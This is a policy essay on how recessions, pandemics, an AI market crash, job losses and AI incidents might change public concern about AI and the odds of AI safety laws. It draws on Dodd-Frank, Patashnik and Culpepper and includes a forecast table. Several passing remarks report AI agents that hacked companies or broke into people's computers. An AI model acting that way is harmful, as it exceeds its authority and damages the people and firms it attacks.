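The recession that weakened the climate bill helped to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest reform of American financial regulation since the 1930s. The Senate approved it by 60 to 39 on July 15, 2010, a week before Reid gave up on the climate bill. Voters blamed banks for unemployment, so each month of bad economic news strengthened the case for regulating them. Three Republicans supplied the votes that the Democrats lacked. Some of the proposals were also ready before the crash. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had called for an agency to protect borrowers, and Dodd-Frank created the Consumer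 Financial Protection Bureau to do that job.

The Dodd-Frank Act passed 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the chance to pass a law can last a long time when the crisis itself keeps the problem in view. The act left regulators to write about 400 rules after most voters had stopped following the subject, and banks lobbied over them. In 2018, with unemployment around 4%, Congress raised the asset level at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, with some Democrats voting in favor. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and weak supervision, and said the looser rules had contributed.

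A crisis can also fail to produce lasting policy on its own cause. Congress has repeatedly increased pandemic funding during outbreaks and cut it between them. It approved about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006, when people feared that bird flu would spread, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. But annual funding for the main federal program that prepares hospitals for emergencies fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020, the year COVID-19 arrived.

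The pattern held even for COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans. In September 2021, when the virus was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded the plan. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025.

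When public attention fades, bank rules stay in force until someone repeals them, but money for pandemic preparedness runs out unless Congress renews it. Successful preparedness is also hard to see, so preventing a pandemic wins nobody an election. Bank bailouts gave voters something to be angry about for years, while many people wanted to forget the pandemic.

### The retreat on AI safety in 2025

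In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of possible catastrophic harm from AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In February 2025 the equivalent meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit and was mostly about investment.

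*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists other signs of the change. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was given the new task of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. No statute had created it, so the Trump administration could change its purpose without asking Congress. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that summer did not include the word "safety".

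The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and began to loosen it before much of it had taken effect. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as August 2028, saying this would make European companies more competitive. Lawmakers have since agreed to a delay. The proposal did not postpone the duties of companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. European officials changed the dates but kept most of the law, as happened with American car standards in 1974.

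Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the government kept postponing the bill, which has not become law. Kraus notes that the government still published a plan for AI's economic opportunities in the first half of 2025.

A fall in public concern doesn't explain the retreat. Americans' general concern about AI held steady from 2023 to 2025, and most thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Fear of extinction dipped in YouGov's polls, but the low came a month after the Paris summit, and France, Germany and Italy had already turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. Politicians' silence may also have caused some of the dip. This evidence is weakest for Europe, because all the polls are American.

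Kraus puts more weight on other causes. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and thought AI rules would make it harder to compete with China. Companies lobbied hard. AI was also earning substantial revenue, so governments had more to lose by slowing it. France's reversal came before Trump's election and soon after the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the AI Act could kill the company.

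The first political window for AI safety narrowed without a recession, a war or a collapse in public concern, though it did not close everywhere. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in September California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governors of both parties had publicly opposed the ban, while decisions such as renaming an institute drew little notice.

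### Why some laws outlast the attention

In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens after the passage of laws that benefit the general public and cost organized groups money. Such laws can pass when the public is paying attention, but their opponents are still there when the public has moved on. In *How to sustain reforms*, a review of the book, Kelman (2008) calls these the hardest reforms to achieve because they lack powerful interest groups behind them.

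Patashnik found that laws last longer when they change who has a stake in them. Companies make investments that would lose value if Congress repealed the law, new groups form to defend it, and opponents lose influence or divide. For example, after car emission standards led carmakers to fit catalytic converters and oil companies to sell the unleaded gasoline the converters needed, repeal would have wasted money that both had already spent. The British Climate Change Act mostly created targets and an advisory committee, so fewer people would lose something definite if Parliament repealed it.

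Federal programs that survive their first ten years are much more likely to continue unaltered. Patashnik made this point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, citing research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that tracked federal programs in general, not just famous ones. In its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At 4.5% a year, more than a third of programs would end or change within a decade. Outright termination was rarer, at about 1% a year.

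These figures cover existing programs, so they leave out proposals that never became law, such as Waxman-Markey. They also can't show what would have happened without a given law. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of an economics paper, points out that the value of passing a policy depends on whether it lasts and whether it would have passed later anyway. If Congress had not passed a clean air law in 1970, it might well have passed one in 1977, though it would probably have been weaker.

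Support from both parties matters more to a law's survival than the size of the winning vote. Patashnik described a finding by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party. Nixon's environmental laws had broad support from both parties, which Waxman-Markey lacked. Dodd-Frank passed with almost no Republican votes, and Republicans led the effort to loosen it in 2018, even though it was by then much better known than most laws.

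Patashnik also gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes, especially on complicated subjects that few people follow. So the 86% of Americans who favor independent safety standards for AI companies could help get a law through Congress but do little to keep it in force. He trusts organized groups more, because they notice when someone changes a rule that affects them.

An AI safety law would start with the disadvantages Patashnik describes. Everyone would benefit a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, but nobody could see that benefit, and a few very rich companies would pay for it. A law that required outside testing would at least create testing firms that would lose business if it were repealed, and AI companies that had already paid for safety work might prefer rules that made their competitors do the same. A law that relied on voluntary commitments or an annual budget would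 have few such defenders when the next administration took office.

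## When AI itself is blamed for the economic shock

The 2008 recession and the pandemic competed with climate change for public attention because climate change had caused neither. A recession that voters blamed on AI would draw attention to AI instead, so the closer precedent could be the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed while voters were angry at banks.

AI could cause a downturn in two ways. Investors could stop paying for chips and data centers, or AI could do so much work that employers need fewer people. The two would probably affect public opinion differently, because an investment crash would suggest that AI companies had exaggerated what their products could do, while mass job losses would suggest that the products worked.

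### A fall in AI investment

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. On November 5, two days after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq, which includes more technology companies, entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its recent high. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell another 10% in the week ending November 20, its worst week since March 2020.

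This is not yet an AI crash, because a crash would have to last and reduce investment. Hank Smith, an investment strategist, told NPR that AI could stay out of favor through next year. But Anthropic's shares, which ended that week close to their offer price, were about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune.

American growth depends on AI spending, though economists disagree about how much. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment grew by 37.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) attributes nearly all the growth in investment to AI, and the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research group, cites an estimate that AI investment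 accounted for over 90% of growth in the first half of 2025 (*After the AI Crash*, 2026).

That figure probably exaggerates what the economy would lose if the spending stopped, because American companies import much of the equipment. Suppose they spend an extra $100 billion on AI, including $60 billion on foreign chips. Investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP counts only what the country produces, so it rises by $40 billion, and the economy would directly lose that amount if the spending ended. Similarly, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the net contribution of AI investment in the third quarter was more modest than the headline figures suggest.

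Lost savings could do more damage. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a warning by Gita Gopinath, a former IMF chief economist, that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households over $20 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. That would reduce yearly spending by $600 billion, about 2% of GDP, or roughly a year's normal growth.

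The public's reaction would depend on how far the damage spread. After the dot-com crash, 200,000 people lost their jobs in Silicon Valley and the country had a mild recession. After 2008, nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. Ramzanali thinks an AI crash could look more like 2008 because the companies own parts of one another. Chipmakers and cloud companies have bought stakes in AI developers, which use the money to buy their chips and computing power. If OpenAI cut its spending, its suppliers would lose sales and their stakes in OpenAI would lose value. Pension funds and insurers have also lent money for data centers, often through private funds that disclose little.

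The companies have to earn far more to justify their investment. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that $5 trillion of spending over five years would require $650 billion of revenue a year, compared with the $17 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in 2025. Revenue has since grown quickly, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's alone at an annual rate of about $50 billion in November 2026.

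### AI replacing workers

The evidence that AI is reducing employment is suggestive but disputed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by two research and training groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off.

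Besides AI, the researchers point to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic as possible causes. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share barely changed across the whole economy. That fits the AI explanation, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so some of the fall could be a return to normal.

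*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from an investment firm, found an effect on pay instead. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, but employment did not detectably change. The effect was largest among low earners rather than the office workers in the missing-jobs estimate. The data end before 2026, when AI systems became much better at long tasks.

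Forecasts are more alarming than the evidence so far. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that this could happen within four years and describes Anthropic's scenarios for three levels of disruption. In the same month, *The Economist* ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed" (listed in Burning Glass Institute, *In the news*).

Voters may blame AI for job losses before economists agree that it caused them. Ramzanali notes that some companies announce layoffs in anticipation of AI, or blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But slow hiring is harder to show on television than a factory closure. It most hurts young people looking for their first office job. Concern about AI has also risen most among under-30s, though perhaps for other reasons.

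### The case that a crash would help regulation

Ramzanali argues that Congress would rush to respond to a crash and would ignore any large reform that nobody had prepared. As evidence, Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that after the 2008 crisis many of the bolder ideas for changing banking, such as letting post offices offer accounts, took about five years to get a serious hearing. Elizabeth Warren's proposal for an agency to protect borrowers did better, partly because it already existed.

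*After the AI Crash* therefore sets out eight proposals for Congress and prosecutors to have ready:

1. Ban the circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers if they help cause the crash, make companies disclose data center debt, and end state and local subsidies.
2. Prosecute any fraud.
3. Buy bankrupt companies' data centers cheaply and use them to offer public computing.
4. Keep paying for AI research that serves the public, in fields such as medicine.
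5. Expand unemployment insurance, hire people who lose their jobs for public work, and limit surveillance of workers.
6. Separate the business of AI models from the ownership of data centers, as a 1933 law separated ordinary banking from investment banking.
7. Regulate the largest digital services like utilities and create an agency for AI and digital markets.
8. Ban business models that depend on surveillance, such as advertising based on personal data.

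These proposals mostly concern money, jobs and market power. Ramzanali wrote about the consequences of over-investment and set aside other AI crises, such as a national security incident. The new agency would already have staff and legal powers, so it could later test models for dangerous abilities if Congress gave it that job.

Remmelt Ellen, an activist who wants to restrict AI companies, would rather campaign during a market crash than after an AI disaster, because waiting for a disaster could mean waiting until many people die. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 forum post, Ellen predicted that in a crash AI developers would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be outraged by the waste. Ellen wants donors to fund a movement outside the AI safety community, led by experienced organizers who can unite artists, privacy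 campaigners, environmentalists and religious groups. The rules Ellen lists for such a coalition include limits on computing power, product liability and protections for workers. The post did not explain how the movement would work, as a commenter complained.

Other commenters doubted that a crash would stop AI development. Companies can quickly cut spending on training while they keep selling the models they have, and a glut of chips would make computing cheap for the remaining researchers. Ellen accepted this and worried that those researchers might use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI. The leading companies are also richer now. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported, which could pay for a lot of research during a slump. So a crash might weaken AI companies' influence in Congress without slowing their work much.

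### The case that a crash would hurt AI safety

People who warn about advanced AI have earned much of their credibility by correctly predicting that it would improve faster than most expected. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would look like evidence against them even if the technology kept improving. Legislators would remember the boldest forecasts, and proposals for preventing catastrophe would lose support because they depend on legislators taking those forecasts seriously. Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. The danger could therefore keep growing while fewer politicians believed in it, and populists could promote cruder measures against AI.

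Ellen and Leicht agree that after a crash it would be hard to persuade people of the dangers of powerful AI. Ellen proposes that other groups lead, while Leicht advises advocates to keep quiet until interest returns. Keeping quiet is risky if the chance to pass a law lasts only a few months. The advice also suited 2025 better than it suits late 2026. Leicht wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when the case for safety rules rested largely on forecasts. Campaigners can now also point to the summer's AI break-ins, and that evidence would still hold after a crash.

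Share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is. NPR attributed November's losses to higher interest rates, the Democrats' victory in the midterms and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal. But someone who reads that the AI bubble has burst may decide that the technology was hype and so can't be dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines can change people's views of AI's capabilities, though nobody seems to have tested headlines about a crash.

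Governments might also protect the industry because they need the growth. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI investment but backed away from the idea after a public outcry, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Weeks later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". If politicians accept that argument, they will see any rule that slows AI as a threat to the economy. Because shares fell after voters backed limits on data centers, opponents of such limits could blame a crash on regulation instead of on AI.

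The Open Markets Institute thinks politicians would have good reason to refuse a bailout, since the public disliked the bank bailouts after 2008 and already dislikes data centers. But governments can also help through tax breaks. Ramzanali told Hendrix that 30 to 40 states already give them to data centers, which could become a slow bailout. Missouri's sales tax exemption requires a company to invest $25 million and create just ten jobs. A government that guaranteed AI companies' loans would lose money if safety rules hurt their business, but it could also demand safety testing in return for the guarantee.

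### Which worry would grow

Anger at AI companies could rise without increasing support for rules on catastrophic risk. Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, loses her job to accounting software. She might want better unemployment pay or a tax on companies that automate. Testing whether AI systems could help someone build a weapon would not get her job back.

Most remedies that policymakers already propose for job losses are of this kind. Irwin and Brown describe a plan by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. RAISE US, founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, has over $500 million for training and is exploring changes to corporate taxes, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft,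 Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. AI companies can support programs like these without accepting any limits on their models.

Electricity bills could keep people angry even after data center construction stopped. Utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centers. If those centers closed, utilities might ask regulators to let them charge households for unneeded power plants, a Harvard energy lawyer told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users such as data centers, which would reduce this risk.

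| What people blame AI companies for | Remedy they are likely to want | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Unemployment pay, training, public jobs, limits on automation | Little, unless the limits slow AI development |
| Higher electricity bills | Special rates for data centers, limits on building them | Some, if limits reduce the computing available |
| Lost savings | Financial rules, prosecutions | Little |
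| Bailouts | No public money, or public ownership in return | Could go either way, since owners can set safety rules but also want profits |

### Linking everyday harms to catastrophic risk

Some campaigners think they can turn these worries into support for broader safety rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, and each person chose the most and least compelling from 15 sets of four. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

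Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms can lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. Their example is the public reaction to teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Laws written in response could require companies to test models before release, accept independent audits and pay for the harm they cause. Once regulators had the staff and powers to enforce such rules, they could extend them to more dangerous systems. People similarly came to treat air quality, wildlife and energy security as one issue, "the environment", which was large enough to support lasting policy.

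The message test measured which themes people prefer, not whether any of them would lead to a law. One theme has to rank last even if all six persuade people. The researchers also ran the test in October 2025, before the AI break-ins and the surge of interest in extinction in September 2026, so warnings about catastrophe might do better now. The jobs theme has a weakness that the ranking doesn't measure. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

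Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. Companies could also organize against the campaign and call it a moral panic. Voters might feel misled if they learned that a jobs campaign was really about extinction, so campaigners would need to be open about both aims.

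Measures against catastrophic AI risk overlap much more with protecting children than with protecting jobs. Testing a chatbot before release could reveal that it encourages suicide, and the same inspectors could check whether it helps people make weapons. But safety tests would not stop a model from replacing a bookkeeper. Limits on computing power might address both job losses and catastrophic risk, because they could slow AI development as a whole. They would be easiest to defend while AI was taking jobs and companies were still expanding. After a crash, many voters would see little reason to slow an industry that was already shrinking.

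## A forecast for AI concern and the timing of governance

In a severe recession, the share of Americans who are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival would probably fall from 38% to about 30%, and most people would still favor safety rules. Congress would change more than the public, because its members would have less time for AI and would be more afraid of slowing the economy. A war or a pandemic would do less lasting damage to public concern. An AI crash might do more, but the evidence for that is thin. These estimates depend on how closely AI resembles the older issues researchers have studied, above all climate change.

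### Does AI fit the issue-attention cycle?

Downs expected public interest in a problem to rise and fade when a minority suffers most of the harm, when the arrangements that cause the harm benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem does not make exciting news.

The description of who benefits fits AI very well. AI companies and their shareholders profit from fast development, and many ordinary people like the products, much as drivers in the 1970s liked their cars even though they breathed the smog.

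So far, AI also harms only a minority of people. Downs wrote that problems like this usually harm no more than 15% of the population. Few Americans can say they have lost a job to AI, and fewer still have had an AI agent break into their computers, so daily life does not remind most people of the danger. A catastrophe could harm everyone, but nobody suffers from it beforehand. Mass layoffs would spread the harm more widely, and higher electricity bills near data centers may already be doing so.

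AI news is gripping, at least in 2026. Agents have hacked companies, and a researcher has resigned with a warning about human extinction. But the riots Downs described were gripping too, and public interest dropped when they stopped. Reports of misbehaving AI agents could also become as routine as reports of stolen passwords.

AI will therefore probably go through the cycle, with more revivals than poverty had. This is only a loose guide, because Downs wrote that such problems have these characteristics "to some degree" (quoted in Thingfinder) and gave no way to score them.

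### AI compared with climate change

Concern about AI is probably easier to lose than concern about climate change was. Climate concern barely moved in most of the pandemic panels, but people had known about the issue for much longer. Americans had been hearing about global warming for about twenty years when Lehman Brothers failed, and strong worry still fell by about a third between 2008 and 2011. The argument that AI could cause human extinction reached most people only in 2023. In YouGov's polls, fear of extinction by AI then fell nine points in two years without a recession.

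AI does not yet divide the parties as climate change does. That makes a law easier to pass, but it also means neither party's voters treat concern about AI as part of their identity. After the parties split over climate change, Democrats' concern kept rising while Republicans' hardly recovered. A similar split over AI might barely change average national concern but still deprive a bill of the Republican Senate votes it needs.

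New events should help concern about AI recover. Extreme weather had little effect on American climate opinion in the first study by Brulle and colleagues, perhaps because a storm, unlike an AI break-in, has no obvious culprit. Four large companies disclosed AI incidents within nine weeks in the summer of 2026.

Personal experience could raise or lower concern. Many people now use AI at work, and familiarity may make them less worried. Since 2023, general concern has fallen among Americans aged 50 to 64 but risen among those under 30, who are also the most exposed to weak hiring. Concern about AI should fluctuate more than climate concern did, so the forecast has wide ranges.

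### The forecast

The forecast covers five shocks:

- **Recession not blamed on AI:** unemployment rises by four points within two years.
- **War or pandemic:** it dominates the news for at least two months, without mass unemployment.
- **AI crash:** AI shares lose about half their value for a year or more, and investment falls.
- **AI job losses:** unemployment rises by two points, and most voters blame AI.
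- **Serious AI incident:** an AI system, or someone using one, kills people or shuts down an essential service for days.

The forecast measures concern by the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival (38%), and policy support by the share who favor independent safety standards (86%). For salience, it uses AI's 35% in AP-NORC's October poll, because Gallup's 1% is too low to show a decline. News attention is the number of stories about AI's dangers. Legislative action is the chance that Congress passes a binding safety law for the most powerful models within two years, and its starting value of 25% is a judgement.

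Each cell gives the direction and size of the change, how long it would last, and the level of confidence in the direction. A "J" marks cells that rest mainly on judgement, because nobody has measured a close enough case.

| | Recession not blamed on AI | War or pandemic | AI crash | AI job losses | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (38%) | Down 4–10 points; 2–5 years; medium | Down 0–3 points; under a year; high | Down 5–12 points; 1–3 years; low (J) | Up 0–5 points; while layoffs last; low (J) | Up 4–10 points; 6–12 months; medium (J) |
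| Policy support (86%) | Down 5–10 points; 2–5 years; medium | Within 3 points either way; under a year; medium | Down 3–10 points; 1–3 years; low (J) | Up 0–4 points; while layoffs last; low (J) | Up 0–5 points; about a year; medium (J) |
| Salience (35%) | Down 7–12 points; 3–6 years; high | Down 0–6 points; 2–4 months; medium | Up 0–5 points, mostly about money; months; low (J) | Up 10–20 points; while layoffs last; medium (J) | Up 5–15 points; 2–6 months; medium (J) |
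| News attention | Down 30–60%; 1–3 years; medium | Down 30–80%; 3–6 months; high | Down 20–60%; about a year; low (J) | Up 20–100%, mostly about jobs; while layoffs last; low (J) | Up 5–20 times; most of it gone in ten days; high (J) |
| Legislative action (25%) | Down to 15–20%; 2–4 years; medium (J) | Down to 20–25%; under a year; low (J) | Down to 15–25%; 1–2 years; low (J) | 25–35%, with laws on jobs likelier; 1–3 years; low (J) | Up to 40–55%; 6–24 months; medium (J) |

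The figure for concern in a recession comes from Gallup's climate series, in which strong worry fell by about 2.4 points for each point that unemployment rose and recovered by about 1.8 points for each point that it fell. At those ratios, a four-point rise in unemployment would lower strong concern about AI by 7 to 10 points. The ratios probably overstate the effect of unemployment, so a sensible lower estimate is about half as much, or 4 to 5 points. The 73% share who are at least somewhat concerned should fall less, perhaps by 2 to 5 points, because many people would move only from "very" to "somewhat" concerned.

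Salience should fall by a larger proportion. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans calling the environment a top priority fell by about a quarter in the year to January 2009. The same proportional fall from 35% would be about nine points. For policy support, the closest comparison is Gallup's question on the environment and economic growth, where support for prioritizing the environment fell 11 points between 2008 and 2010. The tradeoff in Quinnipiac's question about standards is slower AI development, which is milder than slower growth, so support would probably fall less. Even an 11-point fall would leave about three-quarters of Americans in favor of standards.

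Panel surveys from the pandemic and polls taken during the Iran war support the estimates for a war or pandemic. Applying to AI concern the largest fall that Evensen and colleagues found on any of their measures would lower it by three points. American concern about AI rose during the war, but it might have risen faster in peacetime.

The AI crash column is the least reliable. Leicht's argument that a crash would discredit warnings about powerful AI is plausible but untested. The market falls of November 2026 could test it if pollsters repeat their September questions.

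The shocks can also happen together. If an AI crash caused a recession, adding the two columns would give a fall in concern of 9 to 22 points, but this would count many people twice, since someone who has stopped worrying about AI because of the crash cannot stop again because of a layoff. Half the sum is a better guess, with a longer recovery.

### How much room a recession leaves

A recession can leave little room for other issues on the public's list of national problems. During the Great Recession, the share of Americans naming an economic problem in Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009. If that happened again, the share naming no economic problem would fall from 62% to 14%, leaving all other issues with less than a quarter of the room they had before.

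That overstates the loss, because Gallup accepts several answers and a person can name both inflation and AI. Suppose one in three people who name an economic problem also name a non-economic one. Before the recession, 62 in every 100 people plus a third of the other 38, or about 75, could name a non-economic issue. Afterwards, 14 plus a third of the other 86, or about 43, could do so. That would be a fall of a bit over 40%, compared with 77% in the first calculation.

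So few Americans name AI in answer to this question that a recession could not lower the share much, but it would limit how far the share could rise. If a serious AI incident would lead 8% of Americans to name AI in a normal year, the same incident in a deep recession might lead 2% to 5% to name it. Campaigners who expect a disaster to put AI at the top of the agenda should allow for a weaker response during a recession.

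### Risk awareness moments

Writers on AI safety forums argue that AI's policy windows may be unusually short. They use the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which the relevant people are worried enough about extreme AI risks to make drastic measures possible. Depending on the measure, those people could be voters, company leaders or a few dozen officials. The moment could follow an accident, a book, a demonstration or a slow change of opinion among experts.

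With AI, the window may be short because an event alarming enough to change minds, such as a system causing mass deaths, may happen only when AI is almost capable of something much worse. There might then be only months to act, whereas clean air laws could allow a few years for catalytic converters. If AI develops very quickly, the public might never get such a warning.

Public alarm alone would not be enough to bring about governance. The United States and China might each fear that the other would cheat on an agreement, and people who become convinced of AI's power may decide that its benefits are worth the danger. Campaigners writing on forums also argue that an event changes minds only if people already believe it would be a sign of danger, recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. This is plausible, but they offer examples rather than systematic evidence.

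By this definition, September 2026 was not a risk awareness moment for the American public, since only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted a halt to powerful systems. It came closer to being one for company leaders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

### Why business gains when voters look away

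The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has studied what happens to rules when few voters care about them. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, whichever parties were in power. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

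When an issue gets little public attention, managers win because they lobby well, legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and they sit on the committees that write the rules. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a 1997 Dutch committee meant to improve how companies were run. A former chief executive chaired it, unions had no seats, and companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. The committee still served managers by keeping their takeover defenses in place. Managers lose these advantages when an issue becomes prominent, as happened with executive pay.

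Culpepper defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter compared with other issues. By that definition, AI safety is still in quiet politics despite a summer of headlines, and companies may have more influence over a law passed now than the news coverage suggests. His finding may not carry over fully, though, because takeover rules are a technical subject that caused little public fear, while 73% of people see AI as a possible threat to human survival.

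Noisy politics has drawbacks too. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that populist parties attack expertise itself, which weakens business lobbyists but would also weaken the specialists who know how to test AI models. He also describes how, after the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself once the government had clearly decided to impose structural reforms. If a government committed itself to AI rules, the companies might likewise stop opposing it together.

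### Legislating while attention is high

The best argument for acting now is that most shocks in the forecast would make an AI law less likely, and the exceptions involve job losses or deaths. Congress passed the Clean Air Act eight months after the first Earth Day, and the act survived an oil embargo and a deep recession. An AI law passed in 2027 could likewise already be in place when the next recession comes, so opponents would have to repeal it.

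However, public attention may not be high enough to get legislation passed. On September 15, 2026, when alarm about extinction was at its peak, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement difficult. In December, AI bills were still waiting in committee, according to *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026).

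A hasty law could also be worse than no law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weak version of such a law could block stronger state rules, such as California's, until 2030. Weber's single-action bias could also lead members of Congress to stop after passing it.

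The details that a law leaves unsettled cause harm more slowly. When Congress is in a hurry, it tends to leave the difficult questions to regulators, as it did with Dodd-Frank's 400 or so rules. Regulators then write the rules after most voters have stopped paying attention, the conditions in which Culpepper found that managers have the most influence.

### Drafting now for the next window

Advocates can draft a bill whether or not Congress is paying attention, and a finished draft would be useful after any of the five shocks. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan, the Republican Scott Franklin and others introduced on July 23, already covers part of the subject. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase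 with the developer's size.

The value of drafting a bill in advance depends on how likely an opportunity to pass it is. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident before the end of 2028, and that having a finished bill would raise the chance of a law after the incident from 30% to 50%. Drafting would then add six percentage points to the overall chance of a law (0.3 × 0.2). That is worth the cost of a few lawyers, but whether a law passes would still depend mostly on luck.

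There are two serious objections to drafting AI bills in advance. AI changes quickly, so a bill that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could be out of date before anyone needs it. The next opportunity to pass a law may also come from a problem the draft doesn't address. After mass layoffs, Congress would want a bill on unemployment pay, and a draft on testing models for weapons knowledge would look irrelevant. Drafters could reduce both risks by writing short, separate parts that fit into other bills and by letting an agency update the technical definitions.

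### Building institutions that work without attention

An agency with its own staff, legal powers and income can keep working during a recession or a war. Downs expected such agencies to outlast public interest, and Peters and Hogwood found that governments often stay more active in a field after public interest peaks than they were before. A new AI agency would need a founding statute, which the American AI safety institute lacked.

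Fees from AI companies would protect an agency from budget cuts better than yearly funding from Congress would. Under yearly funding, pandemic preparedness declined between outbreaks. Congress could also require the agency to publish a report on a fixed date each year, which would give reporters and committees a reason to return to the subject even when nothing had gone wrong. The British Climate Change Committee's advice gives Parliament a similar reason to revisit emissions.

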